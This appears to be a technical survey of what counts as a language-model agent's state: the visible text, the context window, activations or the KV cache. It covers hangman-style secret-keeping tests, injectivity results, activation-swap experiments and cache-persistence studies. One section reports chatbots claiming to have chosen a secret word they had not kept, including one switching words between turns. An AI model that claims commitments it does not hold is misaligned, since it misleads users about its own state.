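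We can repair the theorem by treating the secret as a fact about the run, the word the host chose at the start, and by requiring that this word can differ between runs with the same public text. Suppose that the run space contains two points with the same public text, including the player's latest question. The secret is s at one point and s′ at the other, with different correct replies y and y′. A public-only agent has the same chance of replying y at both points, and the same chance of replying y′ at both. These two chances sum to at most 1, so at one of the points the agent replies correctly with probability ½ or less.

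The repaired version needs a stronger form of secrecy, in which even someone who knows exactly how the agent works cannot deduce the word from the public conversation. The host that always picks "planet" and the host that computes its word from the opening message both fail this requirement. For a host that meets it, two points of the required kind exist while the word is still open. The player can always separate them by guessing a letter, because two different words of the same length that fit the same clues must differ in the placement of some letter not yet guessed.

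The context window can also still be the state under the repaired theorem, which rules out only the *visible conversation* as the state of an agent that keeps a varying secret. If the host's reasoning stays in the window, where the player cannot read it, the model receives the secret as text and the two points can be distinguished. By default, the newer Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models work this way when the developer returns the reasoning, so they are not public-only agents as the theorem defines them.

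### Forking the conversation

Baldelli and colleagues detect an improvising host by copying the conversation. A rule-based program plays four turns against the agent, and then the conversation splits into several branches with identical histories. In one branch, the program asks the agent to reveal its word. In each of the others, it asks whether the word is a particular candidate and demands a yes or a no. The five candidates are the revealed word and four others that fit the clues equally well. The agent passes if it says yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, and if it has not disclosed the word beforehand.

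A second task, the Diagnosis Simulator, has the same structure. The agent plays a patient with a hidden medical condition, and the program asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms. The candidates are the conditions that fit the answers so far.

Baldelli and colleagues ran each task 50 times for every combination of model and memory design. They used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 and 235 billion. All four are reasoning models, and the plain version discards their reasoning after each turn. Four existing memory products (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS) store material from the conversation and retrieve what seems relevant. Another design, private chain of thought, keeps all the earlier reasoning in the window but hides it from the player.

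The remaining designs add a short private note to the system prompt at every turn. In the "autonomous" version, the model decides when to update the note. In the "workflow" version, the surrounding program makes the model update it every turn. The table gives the percentage of runs that each design passed. For both note-keeping versions, the results are for the simplest update method, which is to rewrite the whole note.

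| Task and model | No memory | Mem0 | A-Mem | LightMem | MemoryOS | Private chain of thought | Private note, autonomous | Private note, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
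| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 50 | 32 | 38 | 2 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 18 | 28 | 10 | 6 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

In Hangman, no model passes more than 14 per cent of the time without a record of the word, but every model passes at least 82 per cent of the time when its earlier reasoning is kept in the window. The memory products don't help because they save the wrong things. In the examples that Baldelli and colleagues print, the stored items are the rules of the game and the player's guesses, which were already in the public conversation.

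The private notes work when the model keeps them up to date. Qwen3 32B passes 92 per cent of Hangman runs when the program forces an update each turn, but only 12 per cent when updating is left to the model. Even with forced updates, GPT-OSS 20B falls from 76 per cent to 30 when it has to patch individual lines of the note instead of rewriting it. The notes are typically under 100 tokens, roughly a tenth of the length of the full reasoning.

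The Diagnosis results are less clear. Qwen3 32B scores between 8 and 20 per cent under every design, and Baldelli and colleagues report that it tends to name the condition openly, which counts as a failure regardless of its memory. Other models fail differently. GPT-OSS 20B usually denies every candidate, while GPT-OSS 120B often agrees to several different words in Hangman.

### Passing without a stored secret

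The fork test detects agents that improvise, but a host that always picks "planet" would also pass, so a pass does not show that the agent stored anything. An agent that guesses, saying yes to each candidate independently with probability p, passes with probability p(1 − p)⁴, which is at most about 8 per cent. Agents without memory score 12 per cent on Hangman, which is close to this baseline. GPT-OSS 120B scores well above it on Diagnosis, at 26 per cent without memory and 50 per cent with Mem0. Something in the public text must have led the model to favour the same condition in different branches.

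A likely explanation is that the models favour certain answers. When Baldelli and colleagues counted the secrets the models revealed, a few answers dominated. GPT-OSS 120B strongly favoured "planet" in Hangman and sarcoidosis in the Diagnosis Simulator, and GPT-OSS 20B's most frequent word was "python". They also set the sampling temperature to 0.3, which makes a model give its most likely answers more often. A model that tends to answer sarcoidosis whenever the symptoms allow it can give the same answer in several branches without having chosen it earlier. This is a weaker form of the exception that the repaired theorem allows for.

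However, habit cannot explain the main result. GPT-OSS 120B has the same habits with or without a private note, yet it passes 12 per cent of Hangman runs without one and 98 per cent with one. To separate habit from storage directly, one could collect many games that have identical public text but different words chosen in the hidden reasoning, and check whether the revealed word matches the original choice.

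Small differences in the table deserve little weight. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines whether models can hold information without writing it out, also checks how many repetitions such tests need. Its estimates fluctuated with fewer than 50 runs and settled after about 150. The standard error of a pass rate p over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 7 percentage points for a pass rate of 50 per cent over 50 runs. The gap between 50 and 54 per cent for GPT-OSS 120B on Diagnosis could easily be noise, but the gap between 12 and 98 per cent is too large to be explained that way.

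### Choices that were never made

Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman by hand on three commercial chat products in November 2025. Gemini 3, which displays a summary of its reasoning, gave the clearest result. In the first turn, the summary showed that the model had chosen "GALAXY", and the model showed the player six blanks. When the player asked whether there was an A, the next summary gave the secret word as "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A. Both words fit the visible text equally well at that moment, and the first choice had evidently not carried over.

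ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also said they had thought of a word, answered the question about the letter A, and then admitted when questioned that no word was written down anywhere. These admissions are weaker evidence than Gemini's switch of words, because the models were asked to "please admit" that they did not have the word, and a model's description of how it works may be wrong. Each demonstration was also a single conversation with a model that newer ones have since replaced.

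GPT-5.1 showed no reasoning in this game. If it wrote no hidden reasoning either, it did not pick a word and then lose it. A language model makes random choices only when it samples tokens, and the text determines the rest of the computation. So when a model writes only "I'm thinking of a word", either the text already determines the word, through something like a habit of choosing it, or there is no word yet.

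The same reasoning applies to a model that we ask to think of a number from one to ten without writing it down. If we copy the conversation ten times and ask about a different number in each copy, a model that holds one number should say yes exactly once. A model that always says yes to seven, and only to seven, would also pass. If the model has written only its agreement to play, any number it holds must be like that seven, in that anybody could in principle compute it from the weights and the visible text.

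*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* treats this as a lack of working memory and connects it with self-contradiction and failures on tasks that require mental manipulation. The present definition of state gives a simpler description. A secret in the model's instructions is part of the text, so the model can use it for as long as that text remains. If the model has to generate a secret itself, it can use that secret later only if it writes it down or can derive it again.

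### The server example with the message still in the window

In the server example, suppose the scaffold has only added text to the window, so the operator's early message is still there when the question arrives. In an A run, that message names A. The message is always correct, so it never names A in a B run. Every point with the same local state is therefore in an A run, and the agent knows that the production server is A.

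The agent knows the answer however far back the message is, and whether or not the server keeps old reasoning. This also holds under any finer definition of state, such as the agent's whole history, because refining the state never removes knowledge of a fact about the world. But if we add a single B run in which the operator mistypes the name and the rest of the window is the same, the agent no longer knows the answer, although it would still answer "A".

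An agent can also give a wrong answer even when it counts as knowing the right one under the context definition. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens in the window grows, an effect it calls context rot. If the agent answers "B" with the message still in its window, it still counts as knowing that the server was A. This is true whether the model overlooked the message or picked up the name and then gave the wrong one, because the text is identical in both cases.

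## The activations of one forward pass as the state

The text in the context window is the input to the model's computation. The model does everything after that with activations, so one might prefer to treat them, rather than the text, as the agent's state. Under this definition, the agent would know less only if the network could turn two different texts into the same activations.

### Which activations

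For each token, the model keeps a vector, called the *residual stream*, that every layer reads and updates. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a pass over 1,000 tokens produces about 131 million of these numbers. The state could be all of them, the vectors at every position in one layer, the last token's vector in one layer, or only the last token's vector after the final layer.

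In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at the tenth position therefore depends on the first ten tokens, and only the vectors at the last position depend on the whole text. The last position's vector after the final layer determines the next-token probabilities, so it is a sufficient state for the next output.

All the activations together determine the text. The model begins by replacing each token with a vector from a fixed list, so if no two tokens share a vector, anyone who has these first vectors can look up the tokens. The comparison result then implies that both definitions give the same knowledge of the world.

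It is much less obvious that the final vector alone determines the text, because several steps in the network discard information. For example, normalisation removes differences in the size of a vector, and attention blends many vectors into one.

### Why different texts almost surely give different vectors

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final vector determines the text for almost all models. The proof assumes a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length. It also assumes that the initial weights are drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and that the model is trained for a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, with probability one, no two different texts produce the same final vector in the trained model.

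The proof starts from the fact that r is *real-analytic* in the weights, which means that a convergent power series gives its value near any setting of them. For two different texts, let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between their final vectors. This function is real-analytic too, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*. A set of measure zero has no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area.

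A single setting of the weights that separates the two texts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the texts differ in their last token or their length, we can choose weights that make the final vector depend only on the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, we can set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first token where they differ. The weights that give these two texts the same final vector therefore have measure zero. There are only finitely many pairs of texts up to the maximum length, so the weights that produce any such collision also have measure zero, and a random draw avoids them with probability one.

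Training doesn't steer the weights into a collision. A gradient descent step moves them from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this map is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero, so it can stretch or bend a region of weights but can't reduce its volume to zero. The weights therefore still have a density after each step, whichever examples the step uses, and a collision still has probability zero.

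An engineer could build an exception by giving two tokens identical initial vectors, but random initialisation followed by this kind of training has zero probability of producing them.

An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the result from final vectors to next-token probabilities. If the sketch is right, even the probabilities almost surely determine the input text. While an agent reformats documentation, its probabilities in an A run and a B run would then differ somewhere, if only in a distant decimal place.

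### Real numbers and computer numbers

The theorem treats weights and activations as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. Strictly speaking, an actual model's weights lie on a finite grid, where facts about measure zero guarantee nothing. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the last token's vector at each layer separately, and lists common training practices that the result does not cover, including gradient clipping and low-precision updates.

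A model's final vector has too few possible values to be different for every long text. With 16-bit numbers, the final vector of Llama-3.1-8B holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry about 17 bits. There are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible final vectors, so some of those texts must share one. The vectors at all positions together do not have this limit, because their number grows with the text.

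A collision affects judgements about knowledge only if both texts occur in the run space and the fact in question is true in one run and false in the other. We would need experiments to find out whether such collisions are at all likely.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last token's vectors for all 5 billion pairs of 100,000 prompts, drawn from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed collection. They counted vectors within 0.000001 of each other as a collision, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. For a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision.

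These searches mostly compare unrelated texts or texts that differ at the very end, whereas the texts in the server example differ in one early name and then agree for hundreds of tool calls. Von Strauss comes a little closer to this case by dividing the distance between two vectors by the number of tokens in which their texts differ. For the worst 1 per cent of pairs, this ratio tended to shrink as texts grew from 16 to 512 tokens. Neither set of experiments shows how far apart the vectors are when one word differs in a text of 200,000 tokens.

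### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text from activations. It needs one layer's vectors at every position and works from left to right. At each position, it tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials. The algorithm uses gradients to try likely candidates first.

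On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with more than an hour for trying candidates in random order. It also recovered fifty 10-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights stored in 4 bits.

No comparably efficient method is known for recovering the text from the final vector alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which works with the vectors at all positions, describes the general problem as one with a single correct answer that is difficult to compute. The local-state definition of knowledge does not account for that difficulty. SIPIT matters to an investigator because a company that logs one layer's activations has in effect logged the text.

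### Why discarding the activations changes nothing

With fixed weights and exactly repeatable arithmetic, the text determines the activations. If the activations also determine the text, the two definitions of state sort the points of the run space into the same groups. An agent then knows the same things under both definitions, including the same things about its own knowledge.

As long as the text stays in the window, discarding the activations after each pass doesn't affect the result, because the next pass computes them again. Even when the server reuses stored keys and values, it still computes the last token's vector afresh. If the scaffold deletes text, a fresh pass computes activations from only the remaining text, so the agent loses the same knowledge under both definitions.

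The definitions differ while the agent waits for a tool to finish, because no forward pass is running and there are no activations. If the state is literally the current activations, the agent then knows only what is true at every such moment in every run. A more sensible approach is to ask what the agent knows when the model produces output, or to use the activations from the model's most recent pass.

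### Rounded activations

The verdicts can also differ if we count similar activations as the same state, for example by rounding them. Von Strauss ran models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families at 16-bit precision on up to 100,000 texts, then rounded copies of the last token's vectors. At 8 bits per number, no two texts gave the same rounded vector in any model. At 4 bits, or about 16 possible values per number, 1,713 pairs of texts did so in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

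Rounding vectors to multiples of δ cannot make two of them equal if δ < m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between any two vectors and d is the number of entries in each. Rounding moves each entry by at most δ/2, so it moves the whole vector by at most √d × δ/2. If δ < m/√d, this is less than m/2, which is too little for two vectors to meet. For Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64, so a rounding step smaller than 1/64 of the smallest distance guarantees no collisions. Coarser rounding may also avoid them, but isn't guaranteed to.

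If an A run and a B run round to the same vector, the agent knows which server is in production under the exact definition but not under the rounded one. The logic of knowledge is the same under both definitions, because rounding still puts each point in exactly one group. Von Strauss rounded the vectors only after the models had computed them, so the 4-bit collisions limit what an observer could learn from a low-precision copy but do not show that the running model had lost any information. Nikolaou and colleagues instead tested a model whose weights are stored in 4 or 8 bits, and found no collisions.

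### States within a distance of each other

Counting two states as indistinguishable when they lie within a fixed distance, or tolerance, of each other changes the logic. Suppose three points have the single numbers 0, 0.6 and 1.2 as their states, the tolerance is 1, and p is false only at the third point.

| State | p | States within the tolerance | Knows p | Knows that it knows p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
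| 0 | true | 0, 0.6 | yes | no |
| 0.6 | true | 0, 0.6, 1.2 | no | no |
| 1.2 | false | 0.6, 1.2 | no | no |

At 0 the agent knows p, because p is true at both states within the tolerance. At 0.6 it does not know p, because 1.2 is within the tolerance and p is false there. The agent cannot distinguish 0 from 0.6, so at 0 it does not know that it knows p.

The agent can also fail to know that it does not know something. At 0.6 it does not know p, but it cannot rule out being at 0, where it does know p.

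Both failures arise because closeness is not *transitive*. For example, 0 is close to 0.6 and 0.6 is close to 1.2, but 0 is not close to 1.2. The points no longer fall into separate groups, and the agent's knowledge is no longer transparent to it. What the agent knows is still true, because every state is within the tolerance of itself, and its knowledge is still closed under logical consequence.

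We could restore the groups by merging any states connected by a chain of small steps. In this example, all three states would then form one group, and the agent would not know p in any of them. With many texts, such chains could join almost all the states into one group.

Whether the agent knows p also depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, the agent in the example knows p at both 0 and 0.6, but with a tolerance of 1.2 it doesn't know p anywhere. There is no obvious tolerance to choose for real activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a tolerance of 0.1 would merge some of the tested prompts after the first layer but none after the last.

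Distance may also be the wrong measure of similarity. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) compares the directions in which vectors for different prompts differ with the directions in which a small change to a vector most alters the next-token probabilities. The five models tested scored between 0.33 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 means the two sets of directions coincide. Two vectors can therefore be far apart and lead to nearly the same prediction, or be close together and lead to different ones.

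### Probes, and information spread across layers

Researchers often read activations with a *probe*, a simple function, usually linear, that they fit to predict some fact from a vector. A probe's output would be a very coarse choice for the agent's state. If a probe outputs "A" in 99 per cent of A runs but also in 1 per cent of B runs, its output would never give the agent knowledge that the server is A, just as the corrupted notes file did not. It makes more sense to use a probe as evidence about the full activations, although, as Nikolaou and colleagues point out, a probe's failure does not show that the information is missing.

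The choice of layer can decide whether a probe succeeds. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence would hold a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues tested whether a linear function of the activations could recover these probabilities.

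In one process, two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. The first bit of a triple does not help predict the second, but the network has to retain it to predict the third. Shai and colleagues could not read the belief states from any single layer, but they could from the joined vectors of all layers. Distances between the recovered states matched distances between the true belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore held, in an easily readable form, distinctions that mattered only for later tokens.

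The injectivity theorem implies that a single layer's exact vector almost surely determines the text, so a single layer is a coarser state only if we also restrict how we read it. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token, which are very far from natural language. They also did not test whether the network uses the belief states they found.

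### Present, used and reportable

The activations of a model that has read a message contain the message, in the sense that no other message would have produced them. Whether the message affects a particular output is a separate question, and so is whether the model could state it if asked. Almost any change to the text changes the output probabilities at least slightly, so finding some effect would be uninformative. Researchers can instead change the relevant part of the activations and see whether the answer changes.

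*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports experiments of this kind, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the vocabulary, the method finds a direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word at some point. Swapping two of these directions in an activation vector replaces one concept with another and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the paper for general readers.

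In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage that didn't mention its language, followed by one of several tasks. The researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model processed the task.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
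| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (with a French sentence inserted) | yes | yes |

All four answers depend on information about the language, but only the first two depended on the part the researchers changed. This pattern held across eight passages. The model evidently represents the language in more than one form, and can write in Spanish while its activations lead it to report French.

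A second experiment used text broken into lines of roughly equal width. When the model continued such a text, it broke its own lines at about the right column, but the readout contained no words for the line width. When the researchers asked for the width of one passage, number words appeared in the readout and the model answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not affect the line breaks. The model was using the width all along, but represented it in a form it could report only when asked about it.

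The reportable part of the activations is small. When the researchers split a concept's vector into a part made up of these word directions and a remainder, the first part accounted for a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. Swapping that part between two concepts brought the substitute into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remainder was swapped.

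The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a concept that is absent from the readout may still be in the activations. The language experiment used only eight passages, and the line-width experiment only eleven. The exchanges are stronger evidence than the readouts because they show directly which answers depend on which part of the vector.

### The server example in the activations

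If the early message is still in the window when the operator asks which server is in production, the exact activations almost surely differ between every run where the answer is A and every run where it is B. The agent therefore knows that the server is A, just as it does when its state is the text.

With a tolerance, whether the agent counts as knowing which server is in production could change during the run. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and, midway through the reformatting, the final vectors in an A run and the matching B run are 0.4 apart. At that point the agent does not know. When the question arrives, attention brings information about the name into the final vectors, and they are now 5 apart. If no other B run is within the tolerance, the agent now knows the answer, although the question contained no information about the servers. The line-width experiment suggests that questions can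 affect activations in this way, though nobody appears to have measured the effect for a single name in a very long text.

If the scaffold has removed the message and every later mention of the name, a probe that reads "A" from a fresh pass in an A run will also read "A" in the matching B run. The probe may be detecting the model's likely guess, but it can't be detecting knowledge of which server is in production.

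Activations are most useful when the message is in the window but the agent still answers "B". An investigator with the weights and the exact text can repeat the pass and check whether the direction for "A" is active when the model reads the question. If it is, and replacing it with the direction for another name changes the answer, then the name reached the computation that produced the wrong reply. If the investigator doesn't find the direction, the model may not have used the message, or the method may have missed the name, since real server names usually take several tokens.

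## The key-value cache as the state

When a model produces its next token, it gets all its information about the earlier tokens from the stored keys and values, because it does not process those tokens again. The agent uses this information to choose what to do, so under Moses's rule of thumb the cache qualifies as state at least as well as the text does.

In most systems, treating the cache as the state gives the same result as treating the text in the context window as the state, because that text determines the cache. The results differ when something other than the text has affected the cached values.

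### How each token updates the cache

Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, write one step of generation as a recurrence:

(Cₜ, oₜ) = f(Cₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the newest token, Cₜ₋₁ is the cache before the model processes it, and Cₜ is the cache afterwards. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from oₜ, the final vector at that position. The weights specify f.

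The model first turns xₜ into a vector. In each layer, it computes a query q, a key and a value from that vector. It then takes the dot product of the query with every key stored for that layer, and with the new key, and divides each result by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The result of the attention step is the average of the values, weighted by these shares:

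a = p₁v₁ + … + pₜvₜ, where (p₁, …, pₜ) = softmax(q·k₁/√d, …, q·kₜ/√d)

The layer adds this result to the token's vector, processes the vector further and passes it to the next layer, which has its own keys and values. The server appends the new key and value for each layer and leaves the older entries unchanged.

Pakniyat (2026) proves in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* that this procedure gives the same output as processing the whole text again. The model sets the score for any later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a share of zero. A new token therefore can't change the vectors at earlier positions in any layer, so the cached keys and values for those positions are the same as those a fresh pass would compute.

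The old cache and the newest token therefore form a sufficient state. Together they determine the probabilities of the next token, regardless of what else happened in the past. They also determine the probabilities of later outputs, given whatever the agent reads later, because f produces each later cache in turn.

Recurrent networks also read a text one token at a time and carry a state forward, but their state has a fixed size, while the cache grows with every token. As long as the server only appends, the present cache contains every earlier cache as an opening stretch, so an agent with this state has perfect recall. (Philosophers also disagree about whether this continuity makes a conversation the work of one subject.)

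### Millions of bits for one token

Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. If a model has L layers, h key-value heads per layer and d numbers per key or value, and stores each number in b bits, then one token takes up 2 × L × h × d × b bits of cache. The factor of 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value.

According to Meta, Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per key or value. At 16 bits per number, the cache entry for one token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 16 = 2,621,440 bits, or about 328 kilobytes. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify a token, and its cache entry is about 154,000 times as large. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 33 gigabytes and the token IDs about 0.2 megabytes.

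The cache is larger than the text but carries no extra information. Similarly, a list of the first million multiples of 7 is much longer than the number 7, but anyone who has the number can write out the list. Magarshak (2026) points out in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* that, with fixed weights and a deterministic computation, the keys and values at any position are a function of the tokens up to that position. Two points with the same text therefore always have the same cache.

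The cache almost surely determines the text as well, because a first-layer key depends only on the token and its position, and different tokens almost surely get different keys. The agent therefore knows the same things under both definitions, as it does with the exact activations.

Magarshak also bounds the new information in each entry. Given the earlier entries, the next entry is only as uncertain as the next token. He assumes that for fluent English the model is typically about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 to 20 equally likely tokens, so each entry adds on average no more than about 3.3 to 4.3 bits of information, however many bits it takes to store.

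The text can determine the cache even when the entries differ from those of an ordinary pass. Oomerjee and colleagues add a small second network that rewrites part of the cache whenever the model finishes a line of reasoning. It changes the entries for that line and some earlier entries that the line attended to most. The second network's weights are fixed and line breaks are part of the text, so the text still determines the rewritten cache. The agent can't know more about the world than it would under the text definition, but it can make better use of what it knows. Oomerjee and colleagues report gains of up to 6.6 percentage points on mathematics tests.

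### Recomputing instead of remembering

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, used six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters to test whether the cache is redundant. Each model generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 by reprocessing the whole text at every step, always choosing the most probable token. Each model produced the same tokens both ways, but generation without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

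In a stricter test, Qasim and colleagues recorded the vectors entering each layer and recomputed the keys and values from them. In layers that attend to the whole text, the results matched the cache bit for bit. The only mismatch was in Gemma 3 4B, where 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. In those layers the values matched but the keys did not, because the model had encoded positions relative to the window. When a version of Gemma relied on this kind of recomputation, its score on HellaSwag fell from 49.2 to 25 per cent, which is chance level on a test with four choices per question. The problem seems to be a fault in the recomputation rather than information missing from the text, since the same model reproduced all 30 tokens when it processed the text normally.

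These tests used small models, short outputs and a single computer. A commercial server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. The order can change the sum slightly because computers round after each operation. For example, if we round every result to a whole number, (0.4 + 0.4) + 1 gives 2, but 0.4 + (0.4 + 1) gives 1. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) therefore advises checking that a restored cache matches a fresh one within a tolerance, rather than assuming that the two are identical.

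Small differences of this kind can change an answer. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025) sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which always chose the most probable token. They got 80 different completions, which shared the same first 102 tokens. When they switched to routines whose order of operations does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

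On an ordinary server, the exact cache is a slightly finer state than the text, because the same text can produce different caches depending on how busy the server was. In the server example, the agent can't learn from these differences which server is in production, unless the load on the data centre somehow depends on that. The differences matter to an investigator, because a single replay of the exact text may not reproduce the original answer.

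### When a token's entry is gone but its effects remain

Rounding makes the cache differ only slightly from one recomputed from the text. The difference is much larger when the server deletes old cache entries but keeps later ones that it computed while the old ones were still there. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) studies this with a *rolling cache*, which holds a fixed number of tokens. The model processes each new token using the current cache, and the program then deletes the oldest entry.

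Information from a deleted cache entry can remain in the cache because attention copies it into the entries of later tokens. For example, when the model processes a filler word after a secret code, the filler word's keys and values may reflect the code. They stay in the cache after the code's entry is deleted, and attention can then copy the information from them to later tokens.

DeLise and Cromelin tested five open-weight models with a cache of 512 tokens. In the basic task, the prompt gave a secret code, continued with filler about trees, roads and weather, and then asked for the code without listing any options. The researchers compared the model's scores for four single-token answers and counted a trial as correct if the true code scored highest. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

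In the first of three conditions, the model used the rolling cache. In the second, it processed only the last 512 tokens from scratch. In the third, it received the entire prompt, and its accuracy stayed close to perfect.

When the code was one position past the edge of the final window, all five models scored 100 per cent with the rolling cache, compared with an average of 24.4 per cent when they processed the last 512 tokens afresh. At that distance, the code's own entry was still available when the model answered, because the program deletes an entry only after processing the next token. From two positions past the edge, that entry was gone. The table gives the accuracy with the rolling cache, in per cent, for the basic task and for a version with a longer phrase introducing the code. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

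| Model | Basic task, 2 past the edge | Longer phrase, 2 past the edge | Longer phrase, 10 past the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32 | 30 | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47 | 35 | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 79 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 95 | 89 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100 | 98 | 96 |

With 100 trials and a 25 per cent chance of guessing right, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The smallest model could therefore have scored 32 per cent by luck, but luck can't explain the results for the three largest models.

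The results with the longer phrase also showed that an entry can hold more than the identity of its token. When the code was the first token in the final window, most of the phrase that identified it as the code had dropped out. Models that processed those 512 tokens afresh averaged 40.2 per cent, while models with the rolling cache averaged 95.8 per cent. The code was in the window in both cases, but only the cached entry was computed when the introductory words still preceded the code.

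In a harder task, the prompt first specified a marker that would precede the secret code. The marker and code then appeared 32 to 1,024 filler tokens later. When the gap was at least 512 tokens and the code's cache entry had also disappeared, Muse Glimmer averaged 62.9 per cent and Mistral 39.9 per cent, while the other three models stayed close to chance. With a shorter gap, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4 per cent and Mistral 54.2 per cent.

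Mistral and Muse Glimmer have layers that attend only to recent tokens, and may have learned to pass information along as a result. The models also differ in size, training and numerical precision, so DeLise and Cromelin do not claim that these layers explain the gap.

The raw text in the window is too coarse to count as the state of such a system. When runs of Muse Glimmer have the same last 512 tokens but different codes, the model gives different answers, and they are almost always correct.

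Under the cache definition, accuracy does not measure knowledge. If the exact cache entries still differ between runs with different codes, which seems likely so soon after the deletion, then the smallest Qwen model knows the code just as Muse Glimmer does but fails to use it.

### How far a deleted message can reach

If each layer attends to W positions, including the current one, it can move information forward by at most W − 1 positions, so a model with L layers can move it by at most L × (W − 1). For a window of 512 tokens and the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is about 16,000 tokens.

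Suppose the agent in the server example runs on this model with a rolling cache. A thousand tokens after the early message, the message has left the window, but the remaining cache entries may still reflect the name. Under the cache definition, the agent may therefore know that the production server is A, although it does not know this under the text definition. If the name never recurs, then after 20,000 tokens no entry can depend on the message. The caches in the A run and the matching B run are then the same, so the agent does not know which server is the production server under either definition.

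Ordinary prompt caching does not have this effect, because it requires prompts to have identical openings. When the scaffold removes a message, the server has to recompute everything after it.

### A document that brings somebody's name with it

Providers have a reason to relax the rule about identical openings. If a thousand users ask about the same manual, but each request begins with a different name and time, the server must process the manual a thousand times. Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (*KV-Repurpose*, 2026) built a system that stores a document's cache separately and inserts it after whatever opening a new request has. The system adjusts the keys to their new positions but does not otherwise recompute them.

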